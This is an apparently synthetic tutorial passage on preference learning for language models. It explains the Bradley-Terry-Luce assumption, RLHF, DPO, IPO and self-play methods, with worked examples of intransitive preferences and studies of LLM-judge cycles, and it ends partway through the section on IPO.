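# Preference learning without the Bradley-Terry-Luce assumption: direct optimisation and self-play

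## Preference learning and the Bradley-Terry-Luce assumption

Preference learning trains a system on comparisons. A person picks the better of two options, and an algorithm uses many thousands of these choices to learn what the system should produce. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text to steer a model towards answers that people prefer. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to give each response a numerical score, then trains the model to produce responses with high scores.

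That conversion rests on a statistical assumption named after Ralph Bradley, Milton Terry and Duncan Luce. It assumes that every response has a single score, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several training methods that don't rely on this assumption. Some train the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Others use self-play, in which a model's responses are compared with one another or with those of a closely related model, to find a model that no other model beats more than half the time.

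### Policies and comparisons

A language model receives a prompt x, assigns a probability to each possible response y, and samples one. The literature therefore treats the model as a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions with certain probabilities. π(y) denotes the probability of response y to a given prompt, and the formulas leave out x because everything below holds for each prompt separately. Preference training starts from a model that can already answer reasonably well, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. This starting model is the *reference policy*, π_ref, and training keeps the new policy close to it.

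Each training example is a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a rater preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Statisticians liked them decades earlier for a similar reason. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traced his interest in the subject to sensory tests. Taste and smell, like the quality of a summary, have no natural measuring scale, and people's senses tire if they must judge many samples at once.

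Raters disagree, so we describe their preferences with a probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the *preference function* p(y ≻ y') as the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y'. If 70 out of every 100 raters would pick y, then p(y ≻ y') = 0.7, even if each rater is certain. No one observes this function directly, but each recorded verdict is a random sample that favours y with probability p(y ≻ y'). The responses in the recorded pairs come from a *comparison distribution*, μ, which may be the reference policy or some other source.

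For 100 candidate responses to a single prompt, the preference function has 4,950 separate entries, one for each pair, and a language model can produce vastly more than 100 responses. Estimating each entry independently is infeasible, so a method needs some way to relate them.

### One score per response

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) assumption ties them together with scores. Each response has one score r(y), and

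p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose y scores 5 and y' scores 4, a gap of 1. Then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so 73% of raters should prefer y. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of −1 and −2 also give 73%, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Preferences among the 100 responses above can therefore be described with 99 free numbers instead of 4,950.

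This simplicity comes from a strong assumption about how raters behave. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. The same result can be expressed in odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The odds are 2.72 for A against B and for B against C, so the odds for A against C must be their product, 7.39. The formula gives this figure before anyone has compared A with C, but real raters may prefer A to C at a different rate.

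The formula assumes both that every response has a place on a single scale and that the logistic curve converts distances on that scale into probabilities. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had already proposed a model in 1927 that keeps the single scale but uses the normal distribution's curve. The two models usually fit data almost equally well, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. On ordinary data, then, the exact shape of the curve matters little, and most of the restriction comes from the single scale.

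### From chess and roast pork to choice in general

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first worked out the model in the late 1920s, for rating chess players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They gave each item i a positive "worth" w_i and set the probability that i beats j at w_i / (w_i + w_j). Writing each worth as the exponential of a score, w = exp(r), turns this into the logistic formula above. The Elo ratings still used in chess are based on a closely related model.

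The Bradley-Terry-Luce model can estimate preferences between items that nobody has compared. In a taste test that Bradley reports, tasters made 372 comparisons among four variants of one product, but none between the third and the fourth. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the third variant should beat the fourth about 62% of the time (0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143)). A reward model for a language model does the same thing on a much larger scale, since raters see only a tiny share of the responses that the language model could write.

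Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper included a small example in which two judges each compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, tasting each pair five times. The fitted worths of the diets were 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47 for the first judge, and 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17 for the second. Pooling the verdicts gave 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, so the second judge's favourite diet came last in the combined ranking. The pooled scores describe a rater drawn at random from the two rather than either judge, and the same caution applies to the scores that RLHF extracts from a crowd of raters.

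Luce's name joined the other two because he reached the model from a different direction. His 1959 *choice axiom* concerns choices from sets of any size. Let P_T(i) be the probability that someone picks item i from the full set T, and P_S(i) the probability of picking it from a smaller set S. The axiom requires

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (the sum of P_T(k) over all k in S).

Under the axiom, removing some options leaves the relative odds among the rest unchanged. Suppose people choose among three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the third response is removed, the probabilities for the other two must become 62.5% and 37.5%, which preserves their ratio of 5 to 3. Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom holds exactly when every item has a worth and people choose items with probability proportional to worth. With only two items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Using these scores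 therefore assumes that the relative appeal of two options does not depend on which other options are available.

### RLHF in two steps

Researchers began using comparisons to train behaviour more recently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Researchers adopted the name RLHF later. The most common method fits BTL scores to the comparisons, then uses those scores as the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm.

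In the first step, developers train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and a single response and returns a score. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Write y_w for the preferred response of a recorded pair and y_l for the rejected one. Training minimises the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

This is logistic regression on score differences. The loss on a pair is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the current scores put the preferred response ahead by 1, and about 1.31 if they put it behind by 1. Training changes the two scores more in the second case. Azar and colleagues note that the fitted probabilities approach the true preference function as the dataset grows, provided the BTL assumption holds for the raters.

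In the second step, developers train the policy to earn a high score without straying far from the reference policy. The objective to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − τ KL(π, π_ref),

where E is the average over responses y that the policy π itself produces. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over those same responses; it is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they part. The number τ sets the strength of the charge. (Papers on DPO and GPO write β for it.) The penalty has a practical purpose. The reward model has learned from responses of a certain kind, and its scores become unreliable for responses unlike them. The penalty also keeps some variety in the answers, where pure maximisation would collapse onto a single high-scoring one.

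Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate this objective through the sampled responses. They usually use a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the policy. RLHF therefore takes a lot of compute, because it uses several large networks at once and generates text inside the training loop, which is slow.

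### The optimal policy in closed form

The objective nevertheless has an exact solution on paper. Maximising J(π) is the same as minimising −J(π)/τ, which is the average over y from π of

log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/τ.

Now define a new policy π_r by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/τ) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses.

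With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π, π_r) − log Z. Log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal. The best policy is therefore π_r, the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by τ.

A case with two responses illustrates the formula. Suppose the reference policy produces each half the time and the better response scores 1 higher. With τ = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response with probability 73%, exactly as often as raters prefer it. This probability rises to 88% with τ = 0.5 and above 99.99% with τ = 0.1. If the reference policy instead produces the better response only 10% of the time, the optimal policy at τ = 1 produces it 23% of the time, because the penalty for moving further from the reference policy outweighs the modest gain in score.

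Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only put responses in the right order. The right order is enough for picking the best of several candidates, but the KL-penalised objective also depends on the sizes of the scores. The exponential turns every score gap into a ratio of probabilities, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving τ.

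No one can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Standard RLHF treats the closed form as the target of training and uses reinforcement learning to approximate it.

### DPO: reading the score off the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, makes the closed form useful by solving it for the score instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

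r(y) = τ log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

The awkward Z is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the BTL formula uses only differences between scores. Subtracting the score of the rejected response from that of the preferred one cancels it:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = τ ρ, where ρ = log(π_r(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π_r(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)).

The quantity ρ is the *log-ratio gap*: how much more the policy has raised the preferred response than the rejected one, in log-probability and relative to the reference policy. Putting τρ in place of the score difference in the BTL formula gives the probability of a preference in terms of the two policies alone, p(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ(τρ). The loss for the reward model then becomes a loss for the policy under training, whose own log-ratio gap takes the place of that of π_r. It is the average over recorded comparisons of

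−log σ(τρ).

Developers can minimise this by ordinary supervised training. They need only the probabilities that the current and reference policies assign to the two recorded responses, so they do not have to fit a reward model or generate new samples during training.

The policy starts equal to the reference policy, so ρ = 0 and the implied preference is 50% for every pair. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(−τρ). This weight starts at 0.5, rises for pairs that the policy orders wrongly, and falls to about 0.05 once τρ reaches 3, so pairs that the policy already orders the same way as the rater have little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

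Their experiments used a default strength of τ = 0.1. At that setting, matching a 73% preference requires a log-ratio gap of 10, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference policy. A modest majority among raters can therefore correspond to a very lopsided policy. This follows from the RLHF objective when τ is small, and DPO inherits it.

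Nothing is lost in the change of variables. Provided that the reference policy gives every response some positive probability, any set of scores can take the form τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) after the addition of a constant for each prompt, and such constants affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The subtitle of the paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this. DPO still fits one score per response with the logistic formula of 1952. It stores the scores in the policy instead of a network of their own. Put plainly, **DPO removes the reward model and keeps the assumption.**

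Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, they used GPT-4 to compare each method's output with summaries that people had written. At a sampling temperature of zero, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and RLHF with PPO won about 57%. Human judges who saw the two methods side by side preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. These results are good evidence that a separate reward model is unnecessary on such tasks, but they do not test the BTL assumption, because both methods rely on it. In another experiment, on writing positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the responses had a single ranking by construction.

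### Dropping the model, dropping the assumption

A method that departs from standard RLHF can therefore drop the separate reward model, the Bradley-Terry-Luce assumption, or both. One described as "without a reward model" may or may not keep the assumption. Azar and colleagues similarly distinguish two approximations in RLHF. The first is that scores for single responses can stand in for preferences between pairs. The second is that a reward model will remain accurate on the new responses that the policy produces during training. DPO avoids the second approximation but still depends heavily on the first.

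That substitution matters because some patterns of preference fit no set of scores, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), practitioners fit the Bradley-Terry-Luce model whether or not the condition for a score holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, recommends reading the model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems a fair description of how most people use it.

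*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name, which drops the Bradley-Terry-Luce assumption but keeps a trained model, whereas DPO does the reverse. That model, a *preference model*, takes two responses together and returns the probability that a rater prefers one to the other, so it can represent preferences that no list of scores can reproduce. Developers can start by asking a language model which of two answers is better, then train it further on human comparisons.

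Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, drops both. It learns from recorded comparisons without a separate model, and it aims for responses with a high average win rate against a fixed set of responses. Generalised preference optimisation (GPO) is a family of loss functions that includes both DPO and IPO. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) assume nothing about the structure of raters' preferences in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, but their framework still gives each response a single number. They attribute this to the RLHF objective, which maximises a reward and so needs one number to maximise. A method can therefore stop assuming that raters follow the BTL formula and still place responses on one scale.

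Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) present self-play preference optimisation (SPO) in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. SPO has no reward model and makes no BTL assumption, but it needs a judge for fresh samples during training. The judge may be a trained preference model, a language model with suitable instructions, or a person. Swamy and colleagues rescale the preference function to run from −1 to 1, so that a 73% preference becomes 0.46 and an even split becomes 0. They class DPO as a reward-based method, which matches the distinction made here.

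| Method | Separate trained model | BTL assumption | What the training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Reward model | Kept | Maximises the learned score minus a KL penalty |
| DPO | None | Kept | Fits BTL scores through the policy's own log-ratio gaps |
| IPO | None | Dropped | Raises the average win rate against responses from μ, using recorded comparisons |
| GPO | None | Not required; DPO is a special case | Applies a chosen convex loss to the log-ratio gap |
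| Nash learning | Preference model | Dropped | Seeks a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time |
| SPO | No reward model; the judge may be a preference model | Dropped | Rewards each sample for its win rate against the policy's other samples |

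## When preferences fit a score, and when they do not

Dropping the Bradley-Terry-Luce assumption helps only if real preferences violate it. An exact test can check whether they do, using only three responses at a time.

### The triangle condition

The test is easiest to state in log-odds. For two responses y and y', let

ℓ(y, y') = log( p(y ≻ y') / (1 − p(y ≻ y')) ).

The log-odds ℓ(y, y') is zero when raters split evenly and positive when most prefer y. Swapping the two responses changes its sign. The logistic function is the inverse of the log-odds function, so the BTL assumption is equivalent to ℓ(y, y') = r(y) − r(y').

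Now take three responses and add up the log-odds around the triangle, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. If scores exist, the sum is

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0,

because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Preferences that fit a score must therefore pass this test on every triangle. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that passing it is also enough. Pick any response y₀ as a fixed point of comparison and give every response the score r(y) = ℓ(y, y₀). The condition for the triangle y, y', y₀ is

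ℓ(y, y') + ℓ(y', y₀) + ℓ(y₀, y) = 0.

The middle term is r(y') and the last is −r(y), so ℓ(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'), which is the BTL formula. **A BTL score exists exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses.**

A larger network doesn't help when the condition fails. It can approximate any set of scores more closely, but it still outputs one number per response, and the differences between these numbers always sum to zero around a triangle. DPO has the same limit, since its log-ratio gap is also a difference between two single-response quantities. Wills and colleagues measure the misfit with the *triangle-curl*, the average squared sum around a triangle of randomly drawn responses. The loss of the best possible scores exceeds that of an unrestricted preference predictor by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If all the true and fitted probabilities stay at least a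 fixed distance from 0 and 1, the excess is at least a fixed multiple of the triangle-curl, however large the network.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, suggest that a finer internal representation can increase a reward model's excess loss. They split this loss into two parts. One arises when the representation treats different responses as the same, and the other when the preferences it can distinguish fit no score. A finer representation reduces the first part but tends to expose more of the second. In their experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. I don't think this is a reason to prefer a coarser model. A representation that keeps every distinction of a coarser one can reproduce the coarser model's scores, so its best achievable loss cannot be higher.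 Any rise in the total must come from the fitting procedure or from limits on the scores.

Data can also satisfy the condition by design. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the BTL formula holds exactly if the preferred response in each pair comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. The score is then log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)). A developer who takes all the preferred answers from a strong model and all the rejected ones from a weak model gets data of this kind. These scores only measure how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write a response. No rater compared the responses, so a good fit to such data is not evidence that human preferences lie on a single scale.

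### How preferences break the condition

Scores fail most plainly on a *preference cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. Preferences that contain a cycle are *intransitive*. In an example from Dong and colleagues, each of these wins occurs two thirds of the time, so each log-odds is log 2, about 0.69, and the sum around the cycle is 2.08. No scores can get even the directions right, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

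Preferences can also break the condition while forming a clear order. Suppose that

p(A ≻ B) = 0.55, p(A ≻ C) = 0.55 and p(B ≻ C) = 0.95.

A beats both B and C, so there is no cycle, and A is the *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other response more than half the time. But the log-odds are 0.20 for A against B, 2.94 for B against C and −0.20 for C against A, which sum to 2.94 rather than the 0 that a BTL score requires. For such a score to exist, A would have to beat C about 96% of the time instead of 55%.

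Numbers like these are plausible. B and C might be two versions of the same explanation, with a mistake in C that nearly everyone notices. A might explain the same thing in a different style, which 55% of raters prefer to both B and C and the rest like less than either. The comparison between B and C then measures correctness, while the comparisons with A mostly measure taste.

Replacing the logistic function with a different curve would not make scores fit this example. If each option has a single score and bigger gaps mean bigger majorities, A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C. B beats C 95% of the time, so A must beat C at least that often. Statisticians call this requirement *strong stochastic transitivity*. Other preferences violate only the BTL formula. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time, the logistic curve requires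 84% for the last pair, but a flatter curve could fit all three.

Preferences with probability 1 cause a separate problem. If every rater prefers A to B, no finite gap in scores can reproduce that probability. A gap of 4.6 gives 99%, 6.9 gives 99.9% and 9.2 gives 99.99%. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. This happens even when all raters agree on a complete ranking. Wills and colleagues exclude such preferences from their results on triangle-curl, and the effect of such preferences on DPO was one of the motivations for IPO.

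### Consistent people, inconsistent crowds

A cycle in the preference function doesn't require confused raters. Suppose that three equally large groups each have a firm ranking of the same three responses:

| Group's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
| Majority choice | A, by 2 to 1 | B, by 2 to 1 | C, by 2 to 1 |

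Every rater is consistent, but the majorities form the two-thirds cycle described above. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in the eighteenth, and Kenneth May extended it to probabilistic preferences in 1954.

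The cycle can remain even if every rater follows the BTL formula. Suppose each group's first, second and third choices have scores of 6, 3 and 0. Two of the groups then prefer A to B 95% of the time, and the remaining group does so 0.2% of the time, so A beats B 64% of the time overall. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. The BTL assumption can therefore fail for pooled preferences even when it holds for each rater, and training data usually pool the preferences of many raters.

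The 55-55-95 example can also arise from consistent raters if 55% of them rank A first, the other 45% rank it last, and 95% of all raters put B above C.

A single person can produce a cycle too. Chawla and colleagues list comparing options on several dimensions as one possible cause, citing Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. For example, a rater might pick the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is clearly more accurate. If answer A is slightly shorter and slightly less accurate than B, and B differs from C in the same way, the rater prefers A to B and B to C, because each difference in accuracy is too small to matter. But the two differences together make C clearly more accurate than A, so the rater prefers C to A. Whether a cycle comes from one person or many doesn't affect the fit, because the preference function averages over raters.

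### What a fitted score measures

When no true scores exist, minimising the BTL loss gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true probabilities in KL divergence, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

In the 55-55-95 example, suppose both responses in each comparison are drawn uniformly from A, B and C. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.44 for B and −0.89 for C, with these predictions:

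| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 39% |
| A against C | 55% | 71% |
| B against C | 95% | 79% |

The fitted scores predict that B beats A 61% of the time, although most raters prefer A. More data would not correct this, because an unlimited number of comparisons would produce the same scores.

The explanation lies in the *average win rate*, also known as the Borda score: the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the comparison distribution μ. A response drawn against itself counts as an even split. The average win rates are

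- A: (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.533
- B: (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.633
- C: (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.333

B comes first because it beats C so heavily. The fitted scores follow the same order because a BTL fit always ranks responses by their average win rate when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ. Dong and colleagues credit this result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024).

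The proof is short. With unlimited data, the BTL loss is

L(r) = − Σ μ(y) μ(y') p(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, so each pair appears once for each possible winner. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to the score of one response, y. Consider its comparisons with a particular y', and write p for the true probability p(y ≻ y') and q for the fitted probability σ(r(y) − r(y')). The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). The comparisons that y wins therefore push its score up with strength p(1 − q), and those that it loses push it down with strength (1 − p)q. The difference simplifies to p − q. At the minimum these pushes balance, so for every y

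Σ μ(y') p(y ≻ y') = Σ μ(y') σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where both sums run over y'. The left side is the average win rate of y. The right side is F(r(y)), where F(t) = Σ μ(y') σ(t − r(y')). This function F is the same for every response, and it increases with t. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

The fit to the 55-55-95 example satisfies this equation. The fitted probabilities for A are 0.50 against itself, 0.39 against B and 0.71 against C. Their average is 0.533, the same as A's true average win rate. A BTL fit thus gets every response's average right even where it gets individual pairs wrong. In the two-thirds cycle, every response has an average win rate of one half, so all the fitted scores are equal and the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if raters had no preference.

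Because the average win rate depends on μ, so does the ranking. Suppose that μ draws A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10% of the time. The average win rates become

- A: 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.5275
- B: 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.5225
- C: 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.275

A is now ahead of B, although no rater has changed their mind. In this example, B leads when C makes up more than one ninth of the samples, and A leads when it makes up less. A developer who adds poor responses to a dataset, perhaps to teach the model what to avoid, can change which of the good responses scores highest. This can't happen if the preferences fit a BTL score, because the true scores reproduce the preference for every pair and are the best fit under any μ.

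The proof assumes that the two responses are drawn independently. If the data include some pairs much more often than independent draws would, F is no longer the same for every response. In the extreme case, the data omit a pair entirely. Without comparisons between A and B, there is no complete triangle, and the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly. But they imply that B would beat A 94% of the time, when the true rate is 45%. Without comparisons between A and C, the fit is again perfect, but A gets the highest score. A low training loss therefore cannot show that the BTL assumption holds unless the data contain triangles on which it could fail.

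### How often real comparisons break the condition

The best measurements come from *LLM judges*, language models that compare two responses in place of a human rater. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. For each of four groups of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive. They presented each pair of answers in both orders to reduce the effect of order on the judgement.

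GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of them. This is close to the 25% expected from a judge that tossed a coin for each pair, since two of the eight outcomes for three pairs are cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases such as favouring one position.

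The cycles disappeared when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and compared whole models. Among 20 models, they found no case in which one beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. They then ranked the models by comparing each with every other and fitting BTL scores. This ranking had a 96.4% rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, up from 95.0% when they ranked the models by win rate against a single fixed model. The proof above helps explain why this works. When every pair of models meets equally often, BTL scores rank them by average win rate, which does not depend on the choice of one opponent. But preference training works on responses to single prompts, and we can learn little about the three responses to one prompt from a good ranking of whole models.

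More recent judges also produce cycles. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested judges on long answers to questions and found that GPT-4o's preferences violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%.

Counting cycles misses orderly preferences like the 55-55-95 example. Chawla and colleagues instead tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which catches both cycles and these preferences. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is bigger and which isotope has the longer half-life. For every three items, they measured how far the majority for the first over the last fell short of the larger of the other two majorities. They then simulated how large this shortfall would be if the models' choices depended only on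 a single scale and sampling noise.

The real shortfalls were larger, even with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. The average excess ranged from almost nothing, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to about 9 percentage points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The simulation uses average win rates in place of the unknown scores, which works best when the scores are close together. The evidence against a single scale is therefore strong, but it does not quite show that no single-scale model could fit.

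Some of these failures are plain errors. Cities have a true order of size, but four of the seven models compared them as if switching between several orders. DeepSeek-R1 14B treated Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in some comparisons and as the 41st in others. Training on all of such a judge's preferences, including the cycles, would reproduce its mistakes more faithfully, so a method that can represent cycles is useful only when the cycles are worth learning.

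There is less direct evidence about people. Cycles among human raters are hard to observe in ordinary preference data, because detecting one requires several raters to judge each of the three pairs. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human judgments but measured transitivity only for the LLM judges. Those judges agreed with the human choices 68% to 69% of the time, so human raters may not share their cycles.

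There is better evidence that people disagree in the way that makes a single score fit poorly. Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture of BTL models to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The largest component (59% of the weight) favoured sparing children and pregnant women. A second (26%) favoured sparing doctors and executives at their expense, and a third had the remaining 15%. Pooled preferences with this structure will generally not fit a single score, though the study doesn't report how often they form a cycle.

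### Does the misfit reduce accuracy?

If the BTL assumption were costly in practice, a model without it should predict preferences better after training on the same data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, ran this comparison with two base models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One alternative to a BTL reward model was the General Preference Model (GPM), which assigns each response a list of numbers, v(y), instead of a single score. It computes the log-odds between two responses as

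v(y)ᵀ W v(y'),

where W is a matrix arranged so that swapping the responses flips the sign. This formula can represent cycles. Their own hybrid model adds a BTL score difference to the GPM term, so that one part captures an overall ranking and the other captures departures from it.

They tested all three on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four answers. The table shows average accuracy for the better of two sizes of each alternative:

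| Base model | BTL reward model | GPM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The gains are small, and minor design choices changed the results by similar amounts. Removing a normalisation step lowered one version of the larger hybrid by 1.0 point and raised another by 0.6. RewardBench 2 is also poorly suited to measuring the benefits of representing cycles, since most of its questions have a best answer. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues built cycles of three responses into the training data, along with a fourth response that beat all three. The hybrid learned these preferences almost perfectly, which no BTL model could do. Dropping the BTL assumption clearly helps when preferences contain strong cycles, but existing benchmarks don't show that such cycles are common enough to matter much.

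Other comparisons favour preference models more clearly. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, cites Ye and colleagues (2024), who trained a BTL reward model and a preference model from the same base model on the same data. The preference model was consistently more accurate on the original RewardBench. But this advantage need not come from dropping the BTL assumption. A preference model that reads both responses together can compare them directly, which would help even if every preference fitted a score.

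These modest differences are consistent with Sun and Shen's view that the right order is enough. A theorem from Wills and colleagues gives that view some support. It shows that the closer a model's BTL loss is to the lowest possible value, the less accuracy the model can lose in predicting which response raters prefer. The loss of accuracy is small in the 55-55-95 example. If all three pairs come up equally often, a perfect predictor would agree with a randomly chosen rater 68.3% of the time, and the BTL fit 65% of the time.

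But the fit makes its one mistake at the top of the ranking. Training moves the policy towards the response with the highest score, so swapping the best two responses does far more harm than swapping two that the policy will rarely produce. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy for the fitted scores produces B more than 80 times as often as A, although 55% of raters prefer A to B.

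Whether this result is wrong depends on what "the right order" means. Against a response drawn uniformly from the three, B wins 63% of the time and A wins 53%, so B is better by that standard. But A beats each of the other two responses in a direct comparison. IPO's objective therefore favours B, and Nash learning's favours A.

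## IPO: raising the win rate against a fixed set of responses

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the average win rate itself. Azar and colleagues derived it from a general objective that also covers RLHF and DPO. DPO overreacts to one-sided comparisons, which they attributed to two causes acting together: its objective puts no upper limit on the value of a near-certain win, and it trains no separate reward model. IPO removes the first cause and still needs no reward model.

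### One objective for three methods

They call the general objective ΨPO, after the Greek letter psi. It needs a function Ψ that gives each preference probability a value and never falls as the probability rises. The policy π produces a response y, the comparison distribution μ supplies an opponent y', and training maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π, π_ref).

This formula uses the preference function directly, without scores. Ψ sets the value of winning 60% of the time instead of 50%, or 100% instead of 99%.

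RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). Under the BTL assumption, the log-odds of y against y' equal r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over opponents gives r(y) minus a constant, the opponents' average score, so the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

The match depends on the BTL assumption. In the 55-55-95 example with uniform μ, B's average log-odds exceed A's by 0.78, but the BTL fit puts B only 0.44 ahead. RLHF and DPO still agree in such cases because both optimise the policy for the same fitted scores.

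Maximising log-odds is a strange objective because it heavily rewards small gains when the win rate is already high. Raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than the 2.2 added by raising it from 50% to 90%.

### When one response always wins

If every rater prefers y to y', the log-odds are infinite and no finite penalty can offset them. DPO's optimal policy then gives y' a probability of zero whether τ is 0.1 or 1,000, so the KL penalty stops constraining the policy when preferences are strongest.

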